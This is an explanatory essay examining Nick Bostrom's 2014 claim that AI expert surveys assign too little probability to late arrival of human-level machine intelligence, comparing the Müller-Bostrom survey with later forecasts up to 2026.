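# Bostrom's view that expert surveys put too little probability on late human-level AI

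## What Bostrom wrote in 2014 and the survey he was commenting on

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reported a survey in which AI experts gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2075. He thought that a 10 per cent chance of its still not existing in 2075, "or even 2100", was too low. The remark fits poorly with his reputation for predicting imminent AI, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell quoted it in 2016 when they defended him against a critic in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

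Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, is about what such an intellect might do and whether people could control it. The end of chapter 1 briefly covers when human-level AI might arrive, under the heading "Opinions about the future of machine intelligence" (pages 18 to 21 of the 2014 hardback, 22 to 25 of the 2016 paperback). The passage is the same in both editions.

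### The survey

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the method in full. They wanted a target that respondents could recognise without a long explanation, and they avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they found that it generates resistance. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the book, Bostrom keeps the abbreviation and the definition but expands the letters as "human-level machine intelligence". He and Müller later conceded that they might have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most working people hold.

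The timing question asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers leave out the chance that a catastrophe stops research. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 per cent probability that HLMI would exist, each time picking a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticking a box marked "never".

Each person's three dates describe how that person's belief is spread over time. Müller and Bostrom combined the answers by taking the median across respondents separately for the 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates, leaving out "never" answers. Their 90 per cent date of 2075 means that about half of the people who named a year chose 2075 or earlier, and about half chose 2075 or later. The three medians may come from different people, so it is possible that nobody in the sample gave the combined forecast of 2022, 2040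 and 2075.

Readers easily confuse disagreement among experts with one expert's uncertainty. A commenter in the online thread *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity* checked a journalist's figure against the paper's graph and read off that roughly one expert in ten had a 50 per cent date of about 2020 or earlier. That "one in ten" is a share of the experts, whereas the 10 per cent in "10 per cent date" is a probability that a single expert assigns.

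Invitations went to four groups:

- PT-AI consisted of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in October 2011, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many took a critical view of claims that progress in AI would be easy. They received the questionnaire more than a year after the event.
- AGI consisted of people at two conferences in Oxford in December 2012. One was the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom hosted; the other, on the impacts and risks of such systems, they organised. The participants were committed to pursuing general intelligence directly.
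- EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100 was a list of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, older than the average academic and with many Americans among them.

| Group | Invited | Replies | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
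| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

(The dates are medians across respondents, as Müller and Bostrom report them. A person who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire, and the reply counted in both.)

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so about two thirds of the sample had attended an event that Müller or Bostrom helped run. The AGI group alone supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and this influenced the combined result. Its 50 per cent date of 2040 is also the combined date, while each of the other groups gave 2048 or 2050. Anyone who cites 2040 as what "AI experts" believed in 2013 is therefore citing something close to the view of the people most committed to general AI. Two online summaries, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress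 Poll* and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, obscure the difference by printing the combined dates in the TOP100 row, where the paper and the book have 2024, 2050 and 2070.

People who thought the question confused may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's medians, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. They found no support for the worry that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but admitted that three answers were too few to judge with confidence.

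### The passage

Before giving the figures, Bostrom warns that expert opinions "vary wildly" and that nobody has measured them very carefully. He then gives the combined medians, repeats the no-disruption condition, and says to take the numbers with "some grains of salt" because the samples were small and not necessarily representative. He adds that the numbers agree with other surveys.

Bostrom also cites the forecast of one veteran researcher, Nils Nilsson, who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates. According to an endnote, Nilsson's target was slightly different, AI that could do around 80 per cent of jobs as well as people or better, and he too assumed no civilisation-disrupting catastrophe. Bostrom judges Nilsson's spread of probability to be quite representative of many experts, but stresses that some practitioners confidently expected HLMI between 2020 and 2040,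 and others were confident that it was indefinitely far off or would never come.

Bostrom gives his own opinion in two sentences, on page 20 of the hardback and page 24 of the paperback. He first says that the survey's median numbers "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Probability mass is a share of the total probability, which must add up to 100 per cent, so a forecaster who puts more on late dates must put less on earlier ones. He then says that a 10 per cent probability of HLMI "not having been developed by 2075 or even 2100" seems to him too low, and he specifies in parentheses that this assumes the no-disruption condition.

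Bostrom then writes that AI researchers have erred in both directions in their forecasts, but that they have more typically underestimated how hard it is to get a system to perform robustly on real-world tasks and overrated their own favourite techniques. He gives no 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates of his own in these pages or in the chapter's endnotes. In the most relevant endnote, number 84, he discusses overconfidence in expert forecasts generally and proposes broadening the intervals.

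### What the two sentences commit him to

Including 2100 makes Bostrom's claim considerably stronger than 2075 alone would. Anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI will not exist by 2100, given no disruption, must also see more than a 10 per cent chance that it will not exist by 2075, but the reverse does not follow. A forecaster with a 90 per cent date of 2085 could share Bostrom's complaint about 2075 and reject the one about 2100. Bostrom thought 10 per cent too low for both years, so his own 90 per cent date lay beyond 2100, later than the median of any of the four groups, the latest of which was EETN's 2093. It was also later than Nilsson's. Nilsson's forecast of 90 per cent by 2100 comes just before the passage, so "or even 2100" reads most naturally as an answer to him.

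Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how far above 10 per cent he would have gone, and either 12 or 40 per cent would fit it. The preface provides a loose upper limit, because he writes there that a big breakthrough in AI is "somewhat likely" to happen sometime this century. If that means better than even odds, and if the breakthrough he had in mind was roughly HLMI, he gave less than half of the probability to dates after 2100.

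Because of the no-disruption condition, war or collapse cannot explain the extra probability on late dates. The remaining explanations are mainly the difficulty of the problem itself or a loss of interest in solving it. Without the condition, the probability of late dates would normally be higher still. In an invented example, someone gives a 20 per cent chance of no HLMI by 2100 if science continues undisturbed, a 10 per cent chance of a major disruption, and an 80 per cent chance of no HLMI by 2100 if a disruption occurs. Their overall probability of no HLMI by 2100 should be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80, or 26 per cent. Comparing Bostrom's sentence with a forecast that lacks the condition therefore somewhat overstates the agreement between them.

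Many of the respondents would have agreed with Bostrom, at least about 2075, though he called the position "my own view". The median 90 per cent date was 2075, so about half of those who named a year chose that year or a later one. He disagrees with the medians when they are read as if they were one forecaster's opinion.

In the passage, Bostrom objects that the experts put too little probability on late dates, but he does not say whether 2040 is a good 50 per cent date. A forecast could meet his objection with or without keeping that date. The table below shows the combined medians as a single forecast, followed by two ways of raising the probability of dates after 2075 from 10 to 25 per cent. The second and third rows are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom.

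| Forecast | By 2040 | 2040 to 2075 | After 2075, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined survey medians | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| More late probability, 50% date kept | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| More late probability, 50% date moved | 35% | 40% | 25% |

The second row takes the extra 15 points from the years between 2040 and 2075, which leaves the 50 per cent date unchanged. The third row takes them from the years before 2040, which moves the 50 per cent date to about 2053 if the middle 40 points are spread evenly. Either forecast resolves both of Bostrom's complaints if more than 10 of the final 25 points fall after 2100.

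Bostrom comes closest to describing the middle of the distribution at the end of the section, where he says that the surveys support no strong conclusion and only "hint at a weak conclusion". In the absence of better data, he writes, it may be reasonable to believe that HLMI has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. This is vaguer than the survey, whose combined medians imply more than even odds by 2050. A "fairly sizeable chance" could mean 50 per cent, but few readers would object to using the phrase for 30 per cent. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage (2015) quotes the sentence as Bostrom's summary of expert opinion. That is not quite accurate, because Bostrom is saying what someone might reasonably believe after seeing the surveys, and he has already told the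 reader that the experts put too little probability on late dates. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises the same pages but omits his own view.

A remark by Luke Muehlhauser suggests that Bostrom would have moved the 50 per cent date later too. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whom Bostrom thanks for detailed comments on the book, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom "both have later timelines for HLMI" than AI scientists tend to have. His article opens with the survey of the most cited researchers, whose 50 per cent date was 2050. If "timelines" meant central estimates, as it usually does, Bostrom's own 50 per cent date in late 2014 was after 2050. But Muehlhauser gives no year, he may have been referring only to a long tail, and the remark is a colleague's,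 not Bostrom's own. His statement makes the third row of the table more likely than the second but doesn't settle the matter.

### Two other disagreements with the respondents

Bostrom also disagreed with the survey about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, which helps to explain why he wrote an urgent book despite putting more probability on late HLMI than the medians did. Müller and Bostrom had asked how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow. The median answers for the whole sample were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty; the TOP100 group gave 5 and 50 per cent. Bostrom assigned a higher probability to superintelligence arriving "relatively soon" after HLMI, but again gave no figure.

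Bostrom also differs from the respondents on consequences. Respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom found that respondents gave an average of 24 per cent to extremely good and 18 per cent to extremely bad, or 42 per cent in total. The TOP100 group gave the two extremes only 28 per cent. Bostrom calls his own outlook "more polarized" and thinks an extreme outcome, good or bad, is somewhat more likely than a balanced one, which puts his figure for the two extremes above half. He leaves the reasons for both views to later chapters.

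## The argument for giving late dates more than 10 per cent

Bostrom follows his two sentences with a short paragraph on how poorly AI researchers have forecast their own field, but he never says that this is why he wants more late probability. Readers have to assemble the argument from that paragraph and from some remarks about twenty pages earlier. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers have a weak record of predicting how fast their field will advance. Bostrom writes this directly after giving his view.
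2. Their more typical mistake has been to underestimate how hard the problems are. He writes this in the same paragraph, and on page 5 of the paperback he gives it as the main reason why progress was slower than people expected.
3. Since the 1940s, the date at which people expect human-level machines has receded by about a year every year. He writes this on page 4 but doesn't return to it when he discusses the survey.
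4. The people who answered the survey were probably making the same mistake. This step is a reconstruction.
5. A 90 per cent date only about sixty years away is therefore overconfident. Bostrom does write that 10 per cent is too low, but the "therefore" is a reconstruction.

A poor forecasting record by itself is a reason to spread probability more widely over both early and late dates. Bostrom argues only for more probability on late dates, so his case depends on past forecasts having been mostly too early and on the survey respondents having made the same mistake.

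### The receding date

Bostrom explains the receding date partly by forecasters' incentives. He calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", because it is near enough to attract attention and far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine. Twenty years may also be about what remains of a forecaster's career, which limits the damage if a bold prediction fails.

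Published predictions do show such a cluster. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to a single date each, and 34 of the dates lay 16 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts and non-experts clustered alike, but Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet column they had misread. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 per cent more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27 and 23 per cent, so the sweet spot describes their predictions much less well.

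Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, judged by eye from a chart of forecasts that the median predicted date had also moved about a year later with each calendar year. He suggests that people with no idea when a technology will come name a date 10 to 50 years away because anything sooner looks unreasonable and anything later feels overconfident.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century, would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. Both periods passed without such a machine, though he didn't say how probable he thought the ranges were. Among early forecasts, these ranges are about the closest thing to a failed 90 per cent date. Most early predictors gave a single year, so their record is a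 poor test of the late end of a forecast.

Muehlhauser, whose historical study is the source of Good's guesses, also found reasons to doubt that experts have always been overoptimistic. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 42 per cent thought adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, denied making one of its most famous boasts, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect, in part because they had learned from the earlier failures. If so, the respondents of 2012 and 2013 may already have corrected for the mistake that step 4 attributes to them.

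### Chess and Go

Bostrom himself gives chess as a counterexample. A fairly simple special-purpose program turned out to be enough to play at grandmaster level, which people had supposed would require a high degree of general intelligence. He speculates that general reasoning, or some key ability in programming, might turn out to be simple too. That is a reason to put more probability on early dates, though a forecaster could take that probability from the middle dates and leave the late ones unchanged.

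Chess is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the simple method still succeeded later than predicted. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer world champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. The board game Go is a better counterexample, because progress came sooner than expected. Bostrom wrote that Go programs, at their recent rate of improvement, might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, two years after the book came out.

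### Late dates in the survey's own answers

Some respondents gave very late dates, so the answers as a whole put more probability on late human-level AI than the medians suggest. Müller and Bostrom report a mean 90 per cent date of 2183, against a median of 2075. The mean was later than 2100 in all four groups, from 2130 for AGI to 2292 for EETN. But respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later. Among about 140 answers, changing one from 2075 to 5000 raises the mean by some 20 years. The means are therefore a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought.

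The "never" answers are more informative. For the 90 per cent date, 28 respondents (16.5 per cent) ticked "never", so they saw more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would never exist, even if science continued undisturbed. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50 per cent date, so at least 21 of the 28 gave HLMI at least a 50 per cent chance of existing eventually. All 28 therefore agreed with Bostrom that there is more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI will not exist by 2075, or even by 2100.

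If all 170 respondents answered the question, 142 of them named a year. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median 90 per cent date for the whole sample falls between the 85th and 86th earliest answers. That moves it from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of those who named a year. Müller and Bostrom don't report the year at that percentile, but it can't be earlier than 2075.

It is unclear whether the published medians need this correction. Müller and Bostrom write that the "never" answers "did not enter in to the averages above", and the tables above that line contain both means and medians, so the natural reading is that both exclude these answers. But a few lines later they use "average" as a synonym for "mean", and a "never" cannot be included in a mean anyway. If the medians already include these answers, the 2075 figure needs no correction.

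Earlier surveys also agreed much less about the 90 per cent date than about the 50 per cent date. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists interviews with 37 researchers in 2011 and 2012, which gave a median 50 per cent date of 2035 and a median 90 per cent date of 2070. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had polled 35 people at a 2011 conference, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives those medians as 2050 and 2150. The 50 per cent dates are 15 years apart and the 90 per cent dates are 80 years apart, with the later one, from Bostrom's own survey, well beyond 2100. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 100 of 123 voters said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never come, though this is a harder target than HLMI.

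### How to combine the answers

Even without the "never" answers, the result depends on how the forecasts are combined. Suppose three people put the probability of no HLMI by 2075 at 5, 10 and 45 per cent. The median is 10 per cent and the average is 20. The median would still be 10 if the third person had said 95.

Someone who thinks the three are equally likely to be right should weight their answers equally, which gives the average of 20 per cent, but someone who suspects that the third person is a crank has a reason to prefer the median. In a large group with a median of 10 per cent, the average can be up to about 5 points below the median or up to about 45 points above it. A reader could therefore accept every answer as reasonable and still agree with Bostrom that 10 per cent is too low for the group.

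It is harder to tell whether this happened in the survey, because the toy case requires an average of probabilities and the mean date of 2183 is an average of years. To calculate an average of probabilities, somebody would have to fit a curve to each respondent's three dates and read off the probability remaining after 2075.

### Dropping the no-disruption condition

All of these figures assume no disruption. Let *p* be the probability of no HLMI by 2075 on that assumption, *q* the probability if there is a disruption, and *d* the probability of a disruption. Without the assumption, the probability of no HLMI by 2075 is *p* + *d*(*q* − *p*). The table uses an invented value of 70 per cent for *q*.

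| No HLMI by 2075 if science continues | With a 5% chance of disruption | With a 15% chance of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the median in the toy case) | 13% | 19% |
| 20% (the average in the toy case) | 22.5% | 27.5% |

A reader who accepts the median answer but thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of disruption should assign a 19 per cent probability to HLMI not arriving by 2075, nearly double the survey's 10 per cent.

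Bostrom keeps the condition that science suffers no major disruption, but many causes of delay are still possible under it. Muehlhauser lists the end of Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper computing), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and a reluctance to proceed because of safety concerns. None of these would clearly count as a major disruption, so respondents should already have allowed for them. Muehlhauser also lists events that would speed AI up, and in 2015 he thought that one of them, a surge in commercial investment, had perhaps been under way when he first wrote about it in 2013.

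### Why trust Bostrom over the experts?

Grace, who ran the reading group, asked its members whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion more than the combined judgement of many AI experts. One participant replied that Bostrom had probably thought about the question much longer than almost any respondent, and called a 90 per cent probability of human-level AI by 2075 "essentially indefensible". Another argued that Bostrom's job rewarded thinking about the very long term, while AI scientists had to think about the length of their grants.

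Bostrom's long thought about the question is a weak reason to trust him over the experts, because nobody finds out for decades whether a forecast was right, and he had no more feedback than they did. A better reply is that he was claiming less knowledge than the medians imply. Someone can notice that a group is overconfident without knowing more than its members about when HLMI will arrive.

### Optimists and respectable researchers

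Grace also disagreed with Muehlhauser, who thought expert surveys were of little use because they tend to sample optimists. She replied that the bias was probably no more than a few decades and that its direction was known, so readers could treat the answers as a limit. If experts give HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2022, the true chance is probably no higher. By the same reasoning, the right 90 per cent date is probably no earlier than 2075. Another participant objected that experts can also be too pessimistic, as when many expert physicists declared human flight impossible.

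AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how the bias could arise. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to choose AGI. In a collection of public predictions, AGI researchers were about two decades more optimistic at the median than other AI researchers. Those other researchers were several decades more optimistic than people outside the field, though this comparison rests on a very small sample. Adding two decades to the survey's 90 per cent date moves it from 2075 to 2095. The chance of human-level AI arriving after 2075 would then be more than 10 per cent, as Bostrom thinks it should be, but the chance of it arriving after 2100 would still be no more than 10 per cent. To raise the figure for 2100 above 10 per cent, he would also need to add part of the gap between AI researchers and people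 outside the field.

AI Impacts accepts that the optimists may know more. In the 2012–13 survey, the AGI group's 90 per cent date was only five years earlier than the TOP100 group's. A higher response rate would not remove the bias that arises when optimism leads people into the field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked a much larger 2023 survey for differences in who replied, but that check cannot detect this bias.

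Grace pointed out that concern for reputation might instead make researchers' predictions too late. Bostrom quotes Nilsson's complaint that a wish for "respectability" had made AI researchers avoid the goal of human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom promised respondents anonymity, which should have made reputation matter less to their answers. If respectability strongly influenced what researchers said in public, their public predictions should be later than their survey answers. In a comparison she called very cursory, Grace found that survey answers were 0 to 23 years later than public statements by similar groups. This is some evidence that optimism is the stronger influence, although people with exciting predictions are also more likely to publish them.

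### Uncertainty in both directions

Armstrong and Sotala give a more general reason to distrust the medians. Studies of expertise suggest that experts perform well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, especially when they get quick feedback. Someone forecasting a machine that has never existed has almost none of these advantages. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long a known kind of work will take than at estimating when somebody will have a new idea. They compare predicting a new idea to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that was still open when they wrote. They conclude that forecasters should dramatically increase the uncertainty in any prediction of when AI will arrive.

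This argument does not depend on the spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted Grace's correction but pointed out that it did not affect the research on expertise, the wide disagreement among experts or the many failed predictions.

Greater uncertainty adds probability at both ends of a forecast. For example, someone in 2013 with no idea how close researchers are to HLMI might give it the same chance of arriving in each year, as long as it has not already arrived. If this person keeps the survey's 50 per cent date of 2040, the probability that HLMI still does not exist halves every 27 years. It is about 20 per cent in 2075 and about 11 per cent in 2100, just enough to satisfy Bostrom about both years. But this person's 10 per cent date is 2017, five years earlier than the survey's, and Bostrom never suggests that the experts' 10 per cent date was too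 late.

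## How much probability later forecasts give to late dates

Since 2014, forecasters have mostly moved their 50 per cent dates for human-level AI earlier, and news reports tend to give only that date. Bostrom's objection was that surveys put too little probability on dates after 2075 and 2100. Most later forecasts put more than 10 per cent on those dates, but nearly all of them predict something other than HLMI, usually something harder to achieve, which partly explains the higher figures.

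### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a more typical group of researchers than Müller and Bostrom had. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports answers from 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. They defined HLMI more strictly than Bostrom, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Bostrom's HLMI only has to match a typical human in most professions. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance of meeting the stricter definition within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by 2061. The 50 per cent date was 30 years away for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America.

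Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than such machines. But the respondents' 50 per cent date for full automation was 2138, 77 years after the date given for machines that beat people at every task, so they gave more than half of the probability to dates after 2100. The blog Slate Star Codex concluded, reasonably, that it is hard to say AI experts have a strong opinion on the matter.

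Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the all-tasks forecasts became about 30 per cent shorter in that year. The gap between the two wordings remained. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the 2023 medians as 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the individual answers from the 2023 survey. Half of the respondents had named the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The other half had given probabilities for fixed dates, up to 40 years ahead for tasks and 50 for occupations. The question format also made a large difference to the probability of late dates.

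| Target | What respondents supplied | Median answer | Probability left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Year for a 90% chance | 2073 | 10% after 2073 |
| All tasks | Chance by 2063 | 50% | 50% after 2063 |
| All occupations | Year for a 90% chance | 2123 | 10% after 2123 |
| All occupations | Chance by 2073 | 10% | 90% after 2073 |

(Respondents answered in years from the survey; the dates count from 2023.)

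Müller and Bostrom used the form of question in the first row, which produced almost the same answers a decade later. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075 in their survey and 2028, 2043 and 2073 in the 2023 survey, even though the later survey's target was harder. Researchers from the 2023 pool who gave probabilities for occupations put 90 per cent on dates after 2073. Grace and colleagues say there is no clear guidance on whether people forecast better when they supply years or probabilities. But Bostrom was commenting on a survey that used only the form that leaves less probability for late dates, so the effect of wording gives some support to his correction.

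In the later surveys, researchers also fitted a curve to each person's three answers, which was not done in 2013. Grace's group used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the curve matched two answers and missed the third, which was always the 10 or 90 per cent answer. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, removing almost all of the 10 per cent that person had left for later dates. These errors barely affect the combined forecast.

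The method of combining the curves has a larger effect. Grace's group averaged the probabilities for each year. On Adamczewski's figures, that average reaches 80 per cent in 2110 for all tasks and in 2843 for all occupations, so more than 20 per cent of the all-tasks probability falls after 2100. Adamczewski prefers to pool the two targets and take the median, though with very low confidence that the median is better than the average. The median concentrates the probability in fewer years, but the pooled forecast still doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2103. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by that year at 25 per cent or less.

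### The tournament question about Bostrom

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions). At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts estimated the probability that Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median answers were 1, 20.5 and 74.8 per cent, and the experts' were 3, 45.5 and 85 per cent.

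The superforecasters thus left about 25 per cent for dates after 2100 and the experts 15, both higher than the 10 per cent that Bostrom thought too low. But the forecasters did not assume that science would continue undisturbed, and their reasons for later dates included wars, economic downturns and catastrophes that interrupt research. The earlier invented example assumed a 10 per cent chance of a major disruption and an 80 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100 if one occurs. On those assumptions, restoring the no-disruption condition lowers the superforecasters' figure to about 19 per cent and the experts' to about 8, so only the superforecasters still agree with Bostrom that the probability should be above 10 per cent.

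The answers also depended on how the question defined the AI, as they had in the surveys. In a follow-up questionnaire, which offered no reward for accuracy, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers to the Bostrom question would give about 42 per cent by 2070. The experts put less probability on late dates when the tournament asked about a single system that passes four set tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning an old Atari game quickly. They left only about 5 per cent for dates after 2097.

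### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires a higher standard of work than HLMI, but is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical jobs. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists.

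The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. That leaves 20 per cent for later or never, twice the figure Bostrom objected to. The experts' widely quoted median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, their median forecasts were a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. If the medians are treated as one forecast, multiplying these by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, and the 50 per cent date is about 2057. Between 20 and 40 per cent is left for after 2075 or never.

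The panel may still have underrated recent progress. It also forecast results from METR, which measures AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

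Some forecasters known for early dates also give some probability to much later ones. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publish full probability distributions for several milestones. The most demanding is superintelligence, which they define as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165.

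Those 90 per cent dates support Bostrom less than they appear to, because superintelligence could come very late even if HLMI comes soon. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's model, AI's self-improvement stalls and further progress has to wait for more computing power. Kokotajlo put only 6 per cent on there being no AGI, a target closer to HLMI, in 2050. That is less than the 10 per cent that Bostrom thought too low for 2100.

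Lifland is nearer to Bostrom, at least in method. For an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, his model gave a 90 per cent chance by 2062. He moved that date to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. So he gives a more than 10 per cent chance that there will be no automated coder by 2075, and coding is only one profession. Later, in April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

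Ord thinks that almost everyone should have a distribution of this shape, with a peak in the next few years and a long tail. He gives two reasons in an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. First, well-informed people still disagree widely about dates, so anyone with a narrow range must treat many of their peers as almost certainly wrong. Second, many of those peers have broad distributions themselves. He forecasts when we will get AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80 per cent interval is 3 to 100 years, which leaves 10 per cent for dates after about 2126. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's complaint about 2100 and still have a 50 per cent date slightly earlier than the survey's 2040.

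However, the forecasts Ord describes have mostly moved earlier. He notes that the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, and that many people who argue for "long" timelines now mean 10 or 20 years. Bostrom's case in 2014 drew on the opposite pattern, in which the expected date kept moving later. If forecasts keep moving earlier, forecasters have probably been giving late dates too much probability. The movement has not been completely steady, though, since Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 a few years ago to about 2030 when Ord wrote.

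### How close AI is to HLMI at the end of 2026

The best available measure of progress towards Bostrom's definition is probably the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

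HLMI has to cover *most* human professions, and 41.3 per cent is less than half. The index also counts projects, not professions. Doing one project well is less demanding than doing a job for a year, and people can do all the projects remotely on a computer, whereas Bostrom's definition makes no exception for nursing, cooking or plumbing. Müller and Bostrom admitted that "most professions" is ambiguous, and this now matters a good deal because it affects how much physical work a machine would have to do. On the other hand, a professional who has been paid for a finished project may be better than the typical human in the definition.

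On a plain reading, HLMI therefore does not exist yet, but it could be very close for computer-based professions. Some people think current frontier AI should already count as AGI, and Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* defending that view. He would set the bar higher but agrees that the matter is debatable, and he compares us to hikers who cannot tell exactly when they have walked into a cloud. Even if current AI does count as AGI, it might not be HLMI, since HLMI depends on doing jobs.

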